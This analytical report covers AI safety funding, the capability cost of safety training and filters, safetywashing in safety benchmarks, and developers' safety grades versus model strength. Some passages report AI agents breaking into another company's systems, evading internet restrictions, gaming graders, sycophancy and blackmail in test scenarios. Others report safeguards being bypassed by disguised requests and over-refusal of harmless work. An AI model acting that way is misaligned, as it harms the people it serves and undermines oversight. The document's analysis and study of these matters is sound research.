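People in AI safety research disagree about what the field lacks most. The case for money is that some good organisations could expand now. The five groups that a commenter said could each use another $10 million were well known, and Coefficient had already funded almost all of them. FAR.AI's plans also suggest that a capable organisation could use a large increase in funding. Inside AI companies, safety teams compete with product teams for chips, and more money could buy more chips.

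The argument for spending on people is that money is growing much faster than the staff who could use it. Suppose safety research had the same elasticities as computer vision, and its compute grew 3.3 times, in line with expected grants, while its staff grew by 21 percent. Output would rise by about 31 percent. If staff grew as fast as compute, output would rise by about 76 percent. Computer vision is a doubtful guide to safety research, but in any research where skilled people matter, output will rise more if staff grows along with compute.

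The case for ideas is that more people and chips won't help much if nobody knows what to do with them. For example, if current methods can't reveal hidden goals in a model smarter than its testers, running ten times as many experiments with them may not either. MATS Research found that organisations now mostly want "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an established research programme, but it thinks training people who can set new agendas may be worth more than adding staff to existing ones. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect people who create entirely new approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work.

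The evidence is currently strongest for a shortage of people, particularly people who can lead research or judge which research deserves money. Funders who can't spend their money fast enough are among those reporting this shortage, and they have little reason to invent it. Some organisations are short of money, especially those that want to depend less on Coefficient, and that shortage would become general again if the largest donors cut back.

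The case for funding new ideas is harder to judge, because they come from people and nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work. But testing it would be cheap. At $300,000 a person, doubling the staff of the analyst's agent foundations groups from eight to 16 would cost $2.4 million a year, or about 0.13 percent of the grants expected for 2026. The difficulty would be finding eight more people worth funding.

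## Whether safety work makes a model weaker or stronger

A developer that cares about safety may spend money on the research and also end up with a worse model because of its safety measures, a loss known as the alignment tax. If the tax is close to zero, or negative, any gap between cautious developers' models and those of other developers must have some other cause.

### Two ways to measure the tax

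One way is to hold cost fixed and ask how much ability the safety measure takes away. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model afterwards. If the score drops from 70 to 67, the tax is 3 points. If it rises to 71, the tax is −1, which some researchers call an alignment bonus. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for reasoning ability but counts any improvement as a tax of zero. Taxes measured that way can't average out below zero, even if safety training helps as often as it hurts.

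The other way is to hold ability fixed and measure the extra resources needed to reach it. If a filter raises the compute needed to answer the same questions equally well by 20 percent, the tax is 20 percent. One kind of tax can sometimes be converted into the other. A tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 15 points, so making up for a safety measure that lowered the score by even one point would take about $10^{1/15} \approx 1.17$ times as much training compute, or 17 percent more.

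Testing whether safety work makes a model weaker or stronger requires comparing the same model with and without the safety step. Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of that step, because the models also differ in size, data and the skill of the people who built them.

### What human feedback did to early models

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to study the tax, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They gave models a long prompt full of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and found that this did not hurt the performance of large models.

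The next year Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback and got a less flattering result. The new models, called InstructGPT, did worse than the original on several tests of reading comprehension and on translating French into English. Their fix was to keep showing the model some of its original training text during feedback training. Roughly, the model then maximises

$$\text{reward from raters} + \gamma \times \text{success at predicting the original text},$$

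where $\gamma$ sets how much the second goal counts. This removed most of the losses, though not all of them.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, found that the effect depends on the model's size. They trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The small models lost a good deal of general ability, while the two largest did as well as before or slightly better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives it as a rule of thumb that smaller models lose more ability. It also says that the knowledge behind the lost abilities is still in the model but harder to bring out.

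If that's right, a developer should be able to recover some of what it lost. Lin and colleagues tried several remedies for losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the best was model merging, which in its simplest form averages the parameters from before and after:

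$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the merged model lies halfway between the two. A slight loss remained even so.

These results leave out the most important effect of human feedback, which is that people liked the models much better. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Feedback training used less than 2 percent as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. By the second definition, the tax was very negative, since making the original model that pleasing by size alone would have been extremely expensive, if it was possible at all.

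Training on human feedback is the clearest case of safety research improving capability. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it, and it became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. But a model that people prefer isn't necessarily better at everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists typical symptoms of the alignment tax: the model refuses harmless requests, pads its answers with caveats, and scores lower on tests of knowledge and coding even as its preference scores rise.

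### Safety training for reasoning models

The most dramatic recent results come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a short course of safety training, using 1,000 examples, to an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason. They used two kinds of example. In the first, the model thinks briefly, in the same words every time, and then refuses. In the second, from a dataset called SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before responding.

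The researchers measured accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and MATH500 (more mathematics). They also asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
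| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or SafeChain examples | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals made the model almost harmless, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7 points and cut harmful answers by about half. For each point of harm removed, the model lost about half a point of accuracy with short refusals and about a quarter of a point with SafeChain.

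The results varied a lot between models. On a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point, though it also reduced harmful answers by less. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the SafeChain examples came from a model of the same family, so training on them disrupted the model less. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers, which went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

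I would be cautious about using these numbers to estimate how much safety training weakens a frontier company's models. The short refusals teach the model to stop thinking after a few fixed words, and that alone could ruin its performance in mathematics. Training on 1,000 harmless questions in the same format would show how much of the loss is due to safety. The training was also brief, taking about ten minutes on eight chips. Some of the tests are small. AIME24 has 30 questions, so the drop from 40 to 30 percent is a difference of three questions.

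The table also shows a spillover from capability research to safety, as reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. Part of the apparent safety tax therefore comes from repairing damage that capability training did. Compared with the model before either kind of training, the SafeChain version is 16 points more accurate and 14 points more harmful. Whether that result counts as a tax or a bonus depends on which model is the baseline.

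Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when developers add safety at the end. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, disagrees that this is true in general. It finds that the losses depend on the training method and on how researchers test for them, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together before assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Later work has mostly looked for ways to pay less. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* projects the safety update so that it leaves general ability alone. Let $u$ be the change that safety training wants to make to the parameters, and $g$ the direction in which general ability changes fastest. The simplest version removes the part of $u$ that lies along $g$:

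$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\, g.$$

A small step along $u'$ then has no effect on general ability, to a first approximation. Many small steps can still add up to a loss of ability, and $g$ can only protect abilities that the developer measured.

Other methods freeze the parameters that reasoning depends on most, or choose training examples of moderate difficulty and reward the model for both safe and correct answers. *Mitigating Safety Tax* also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose shortest examples did the most damage. But those examples all used the same reasoning, so their length may not have been the problem.

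### The price of readable reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning in plain language, a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. But a developer might get the same answers for less money by letting the model reason in compressed text that nobody can follow, or in no text at all.

In late 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more compute in total. The extra compute is a tax in the second sense, a higher cost for equal ability, and a developer can decide how much of it to pay.

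More capable models may not necessarily be harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model beats its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most capability tests, yet its thinking is less often illegible. But the new model is also among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Neither finding compares a model with and without a readability requirement, so neither measures any capability lost to such a requirement.

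### Filters around the model

Training changes the model itself. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to screen requests and answers. The classifier doesn't reduce what the model can do, but it uses compute on every request and sometimes blocks people who mean no harm.

Anthropic has published figures on two generations of filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

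A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a much cheaper system. They first replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads both together. It was harder to fool but cost about 50 percent more. Then they put a smaller classifier in front of it, at roughly a third of the cost, which checks everything and passes on only about 10 percent of the traffic. Relative to running the expensive classifier on everything, this costs

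$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43.$$

Newer models and better engineering saved more. Finally, they added a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The finished system cost a fortieth as much as the expensive classifier and flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. If the first generation added 23.7 percent and the expensive classifier half as much again, the overhead is now

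$$\frac{23.7\% \times 1.5}{40} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026. At that level of spending, the difference between an overhead of 24 percent and one of 1 percent would be about $540 million. This is only a rough estimate, because the systems with those overheads guarded different models.

The savings don't seem to have weakened protection. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got the guarded model to answer all eight test questions as fully as an unguarded one would. The researchers all work for Anthropic, so independent confirmation would be welcome. They also found that disguising a request to get past the safeguards can make the model less capable. One method of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent.

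### One model under two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic began releasing its strongest model in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that in Fable 5, the public version, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 handles certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved users. The pair released in September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, works in much the same way.

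The two models in each pair have identical parameters, so any difference between them comes from the safeguards and chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and science tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, so the 5-point gap is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5 points. The drop from the public safeguards is about a third of the 14 points that Fable 5.1 gained over Fable 5 on the same test.

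The public gets none of Anthropic's progress in cybersecurity. The company's filters fired on all the cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test of known flaws in the Firefox browser. It is the strongest model Anthropic has ever made, but a ranking based on what the public can use would make the company appear to have fallen behind in cybersecurity.

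Filters also interrupt ordinary work. On Toolathlon, a test of office and research tasks, the weaker model took over all or part of 11 of 324 runs after safety refusals, and the filters ended another four, which counted as failures. Those four alone could have lowered the score by up to 1.2 points. On a test where teams of agents rebuild a computer program from scratch, the fallback model completed under 1 percent of all turns, but it completed at least one turn in 72 percent of runs.

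Those two figures are consistent because the runs are long. If each turn has a chance $p$ of triggering the filter, the chance that a run of $n$ turns never triggers it is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.5$ percent and $n = 250$, that is only 29 percent. A filter that a chatbot user almost never encounters can therefore trigger in most of an agent's runs. As tasks get longer, false alarms will have to become rarer to keep the share of affected runs from rising.

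The refusal rates that companies publish can be misleading. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly refused 0 percent of harmless but sensitive requests through its programming interface and 0.34 percent on its website, but it ran these tests without the production filters. The figures therefore measure the model's own caution, not how often a biologist using the product would be blocked.

They do allow another comparison of the same model with and without a safety step. On the website, Anthropic adds written safety instructions to every conversation. With them, the model handled 99.5 percent of harmful requests safely, up from 94.7 percent, and wrongly refused 0.34 percent of harmless ones, up from 0. Harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so the small rise in refusals can affect more requests than the safety gain does. If one sensitive request in 100 is harmful, then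 for every 10,000 sensitive requests the instructions stop about five harmful answers and block about 34 legitimate requests. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the five answers would have done.

Comparing Fable with Mythos shows only how the outer safeguards affect performance, because Mythos has also gone through safety training. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Comparing its scores on ordinary tests with those of Mythos would come closer to measuring the effect of safety training.

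The filters probably hurt Anthropic less than the 5-point loss on Terminal-Bench suggests. Without them, the company might have limited the model to approved users and had nothing this strong to sell to everyone else.

### When a safety score is really a capability score

So far the question has been what safety work does to capability. Capability also affects how safe a model appears, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out a way to measure how much. By safetywashing they mean presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

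1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability tests. For their main analysis they used 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.
2. Boil each model's scores down to one number. They rescaled every test to the same mean and spread, then found the weighted sum of tests along which the models differ most (the first principal component). This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models.
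3. Rank the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. It is 100 percent if the order is the same and −100 percent if it is reversed.

Capability tests correlate with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them that strongly isn't measuring anything very distinct. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40 percent low.

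| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | conversations that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
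| BBQ Ambiguous | avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Benchmark scores mostly rise with capability when the benchmark tests whether a model knows the right answer, but mostly don't when it tests how the model tends to behave. More capable models in this sample were more sycophantic, so a model can get better at moral philosophy while becoming less truthful with its user.

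Whether a safety score tracks capability sometimes depends more on the scoring rule than on the property being measured. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time and always claims 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent. Calibration error is zero for both. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlates with accuracy at 95.5 percent and calibration error at only 20.1 percent. A company could therefore truthfully report a better Brier score after only training a bigger model.

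An obvious objection to the method is that companies with the most compute may also do the most safety work. In that case a safety benchmark would track capability even if safety research had produced all of the improvement. The correlation shows that a benchmark can't be used to separate safety progress from capability progress, but it doesn't show which kind of research caused the improvement. A benchmark can also be worth improving on even if it tracks capability. People are better off if models repeat fewer falsehoods, whichever kind of research is responsible. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

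Later work suggests more caution about the numbers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 newer models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies which are unsafe. The main R-Judge score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on one test of general knowledge, but the correlation was only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that models correctly cleared.

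F1 has a worse problem, which is that a model can score fairly well by answering "unsafe" every time. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, such a model scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. With 52.7 percent unsafe records, its score is 0.69, higher than those of five of the 21 models tested.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. Among seven models, those that did better at clearing harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, there was almost no correlation (0.02). Similarly, the 0.16 correlation above was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but a different selection could easily move the correlations near the 40 percent line to the other side of it.

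AgentHarm may also have the reverse problem to safetywashing. Its score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, not on whether it refused, so a model too weak to finish the task gets credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest and least knowledgeable of the 18 models, was the safest by this measure. But Mistral-Nemo, another weak model, scored badly, so weakness doesn't fully explain the scores.

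On benchmarks that test what agents do, more capable models often seem less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 such benchmarks, notes preliminary reports from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models), though the link weakened when they added more models. These results are correlations across finished models, after whatever safety training each developer gave them, so they don't isolate the effect of capability. But they make it hard to believe that models automatically become safer as they improve.

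### How large the tax is, and whether money changes it

Careful safety training probably takes little general ability away from the large models that companies sell, and it may make them stronger if usefulness to customers counts. But the best direct evidence for this is from 2022. The recent experiments that found large losses, between 1 and 23 points on GPQA, used mid-sized open models and crude methods. Outer safeguards add about 1 percent to compute and lower the score on one demanding public benchmark by around 5 points. They also remove nearly all of the new ability in cybersecurity, as Anthropic intended.

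No experiment has varied a safety budget and measured the tax, so the evidence that money lowers it is indirect. The filters are the best example. Over about a year, Anthropic's researchers cut the filters' extra computation from roughly 24 percent to 1 percent and their false alarm rate from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The probes they used came from interpretability research that wasn't aimed at building filters. In *Safety Tax*, better training examples cut the average loss from 31 points to 7, but also gave less protection.

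The avoidable part of the tax looks temporary, because companies have good reasons to pay for this kind of work themselves. A cheaper filter saves its owner hundreds of millions of dollars and annoys fewer customers, so the usual argument that safety research mainly benefits other people doesn't apply. Once published, the methods also help smaller developers, who need them more if the tax really is higher for small models.

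Anthropic says it deliberately chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that its filters will therefore continue to block some harmless work. They trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than those of the less capable Opus 5. Better engineering reduces the amount of harmless work blocked on a given model, but a more dangerous model then increases it again. More money for filters won't settle this, because a security researcher and a criminal can send the same request. Finding out who is asking, as Anthropic tries to do with its approved users, would help more, and that requires staff to check applicants more than it requires research.

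## Whether developers that stress safety build weaker models

If stressing safety leads developers to build weaker models, the models from developers with the strongest safety practices should score lowest on tests of general ability. If lack of money is the reason, those developers should also have smaller budgets than developers whose models score higher, and the difference in budgets should be large enough to explain the difference in scores.

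### The developers side by side

The safety grades in the table below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converts each developer's chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The capability scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index.

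| Developer | Safety grade, July 2026 | Compute at the end of 2025 (millions of H100s) | Best capability score, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 1 or more | 58 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 1.7 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | about 2 | 50 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | about 1 | 50 at most |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | no estimate | 32 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 0.6–0.7 | 50 at most |
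| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | no estimate | 32 |

The compute figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are very rough because they assume that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips. Meta and xAI have no exact capability scores here, but neither can have scored above 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places and Google's best model came next with 50.

The ranking is nearly the opposite of the prediction. Among the five developers with exact scores, the correlation between safety grade and capability is 0.98. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between three rich American companies and two Chinese ones, which may differ in many other ways, including their access to chips. Still, the table contains no evidence that developers with better grades have weaker models.

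The grades came out in July, a few months before the capability scores. At that time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By mid-November, Anthropic led with 65, while OpenAI had 62 and Google 60, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Budgets don't explain the ranking well either. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a developer with compute $C$ should trail a rival with compute $C_r$ by roughly

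$$15 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_r}{C}\right)$$

points, if everything else is equal. With 1 million H100s against OpenAI's 1.7 million, Anthropic should have been about 3.5 points behind. It was a point ahead, though on a different index with a different scale. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than either of them and still came third.

By the same formula, a safety budget of the current size can weaken a model only slightly. If Anthropic's 6 percent safety share came entirely out of training, the loss would be about 0.4 points. Even a 20 percent share would mean a loss of only about 1.5 points. A developer that spends its money slightly better than its rivals could easily make up for that.

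### What the safety grade measures

Seven experts in AI research and governance assigned the grades, using evidence that the Future of Life Institute had collected up to June 3, 2026. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade.

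The grade leaves out safety spending and includes matters far from safety research, such as military contracts and the treatment of user data. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mostly from its scores on governance, current harms and information sharing. Both companies got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes technical safety research.

The institute admits that it can't check companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and one is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time and fell to seventh place. It had ranked fourth in the previous edition, seven months earlier (Fortune, 2025).

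Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so it can't easily stop them from removing safeguards, and the experts grade companies partly on whether they prevent this. The objection is fair if the grade is meant to measure how hard a company tries, but weaker if it is meant to measure how much danger the company's models pose, because a safeguard that anyone can remove protects people less.

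Two features of the index also make safety and capability look more closely related than they are. Four indicators are scores on safety benchmarks, and some such benchmarks mostly reward general ability. More importantly, the institute chose companies largely by their position on a capability leaderboard. It would probably never have graded a developer whose caution left it with a weak model, even though such developers would be evidence for the claim.

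### Anthropic as a counterexample

Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to the claim that safety-minded developers must fall behind. It has the best safety grade, and in October and November 2026 it had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index.

Anthropic's lead is fragile. In October its Claude Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Opus 5.5 also needs a lot of computation to get its score. At its highest effort setting it cost about $10 per task, compared with $6.24 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and at its lowest setting it scored just 35. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its highest setting, but thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it only tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

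The top-ranked model varies by test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but found it bad at software engineering. It is safer to say that Anthropic is level with the best developers than that it is ahead of them. This still contradicts a simple version of the claim that developers that stress safety build weaker models.

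Anthropic is well funded, having raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026. But it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, so since its founding it had used up only about $9.4 billion more than it earned. Most of the money it raised therefore can't have paid for the models it had already built. Investors probably gave it so much partly because those models were good, in which case the models' capability explains the funding at least as much as the reverse.

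OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure. A developer can evidently build a model as good as its rival's while spending less than half as much on compute, though probably not while spending a hundredth as much.

Another explanation for Anthropic's success, offered by critics, is that it competes by behaving like a capability company. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI systems improve the next generation, and Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals otherwise. The Indian Express (2026) cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements for compute, chips and data centres, which could be worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse changes that weakened its earlier commitment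 to pause when risks become too high.

If the critics are right, Anthropic is a much less useful counterexample. It would show that a company can earn a C+ for safety, the best grade in the industry, without giving up much capability, but a company that earned an A might have to give up a lot more.

Anthropic's reply, that safety work needs powerful models, makes sense for some research. A team studying whether a model can recognise tests and behave differently during them needs a model that can, and Anthropic's researchers can also change how such a model is trained. But the argument shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that their employer has to build them or release them first. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed by early December to admit at least some embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. If they get good access,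 that would weaken part of Anthropic's justification. Evaluators who can test a model but not retrain it would still be a poor substitute for the company's own safety team.

### Small developers with safer designs

Anthropic makes the same general kind of AI system as its competitors. Some developers think safety requires a different design or business, and their work is better evidence of how much caution might weaken a model.

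Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals in the world. Such a system could, for example, estimate how likely an AI agent's planned action is to cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high.

LawZero's initial budget would have paid for about 15 hours of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Even if LawZero had spent the whole budget on compute in a single year, its compute spending would have been less than one five-hundredth of OpenAI's in 2025. The formula above predicts a gap of about 41 points on Epoch's index from that difference alone, so a weak model from LawZero would not be evidence against its design.

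The usual capability scores would also undervalue a system that answers questions but doesn't act. At least 40 percent of the Artificial Analysis index consists of tasks in which an agent has to write code or carry out work on a computer. A system that only answered questions would score zero on these, so it couldn't score above 60 overall even if every answer were perfect. Its inability to act would make it less useful to a customer who wants an agent, but may not matter at all to a scientist who wants a reliable answer about a chemical reaction.

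Safe Superintelligence has much more money than LawZero but is not rich compared with its competitors. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded it with two others in June 2024. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion, which would have covered about two months of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026. The company planned to release no products before it had built a safe superintelligence, and at last report it had no public model. It therefore has no capability score, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is behind or ahead of its competitors.

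The Future of Life Institute grades neither organisation, and it isn't clear that either would get a high grade, since a company that publishes very little would do badly on information sharing however careful it was. To find out whether safer designs are weaker, someone would have to give two comparable teams the same budget and have one of them build the safer design. Nobody has done this at close to the scale of a frontier model.

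### Models held back on purpose

A developer can also look weaker because it has chosen not to release its best model. This gap is unrelated to its budget and can disappear as soon as it releases the model. A pause in training, unlike a withheld release, also delays the models that the company uses internally.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Ordinary customers got a version with safeguards in June. The US government then restricted Anthropic's newest models for about two and a half weeks, until June 30.

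In August, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's models had also entered real computer systems without permission during tests, and the company responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. Separately, it delayed the start of training for an advanced new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft.

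In late September OpenAI paused training again, along with other work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol instead. In *AI #188*, thezvi attributes the decision to shelve Astra to alignment failures.

OpenAI may have given up first place for a few weeks by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, at a time when it had plenty of money. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October, and in the next generation Astra scored 5 points more than Sol. If the difference was the same for GPT-6.1, the shelved Astra would have scored roughly 60, or 2 points more than Anthropic's best model at the time and 3 points more than the best model OpenAI had on the market.

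The loss didn't last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. It took second place, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but did no better than GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent. Despite its own delay, Anthropic took first place with Fable 5.2 on November 9, though it's unclear whether that was the delayed model.

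It is less clear that the extra weeks made OpenAI's models safer. The reviewer thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and warns that it tends to do what an automated grader would reward even when the user wants something else. That is one reviewer's judgment, but it suggests that a company can regain its ranking before solving the problem that made it stop.

Short delays can still decide who is ahead. The lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). When the leaders are this close, a company that delays a release by a month for safety reasons can fall from first to third even if it is just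 as good at building models.

In its safety index, the Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Yet in these episodes, two of them paused some of their training unilaterally within a few months of the index's June cut-off. The pauses were short, and most followed embarrassing incidents. They show that companies will accept a small, temporary model gap when they have just seen their own systems misbehave, but not that either company would stop for six months while a rival caught up.

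### Why a handful of companies cannot settle the matter

Anthropic might have been even further ahead if it had never cared about safety. Comparing it with OpenAI can't rule this out, because the two also differ in their staff, data, customers and research choices. The table covers only seven developers, with exact capability scores for only five, which is too few to separate the effect of stressing safety from the other plausible explanations.

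Money could explain both good grades and good models. Rich companies can afford large training runs, and they can also afford to test for dangerous capabilities, pay outsiders to find flaws, and assign staff to complete a 35-question survey. Success could also lead companies to do more safety work, because a company with a popular product has more to lose from a scandal. Or a reputation for safety could attract good researchers, who build good models. Each of these effects would produce the pattern in the table even if safety work made models somewhat weaker.

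Comparing a single company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. thezvi expected Opus 5.5 to restore Anthropic's position after its weak third quarter of 2026. There is no sign that Anthropic cared much more about safety in the summer than in the autumn, so a developer's ranking evidently changes substantially for other reasons. Any effect of safety emphasis would have to be large to be distinguishable from those changes.

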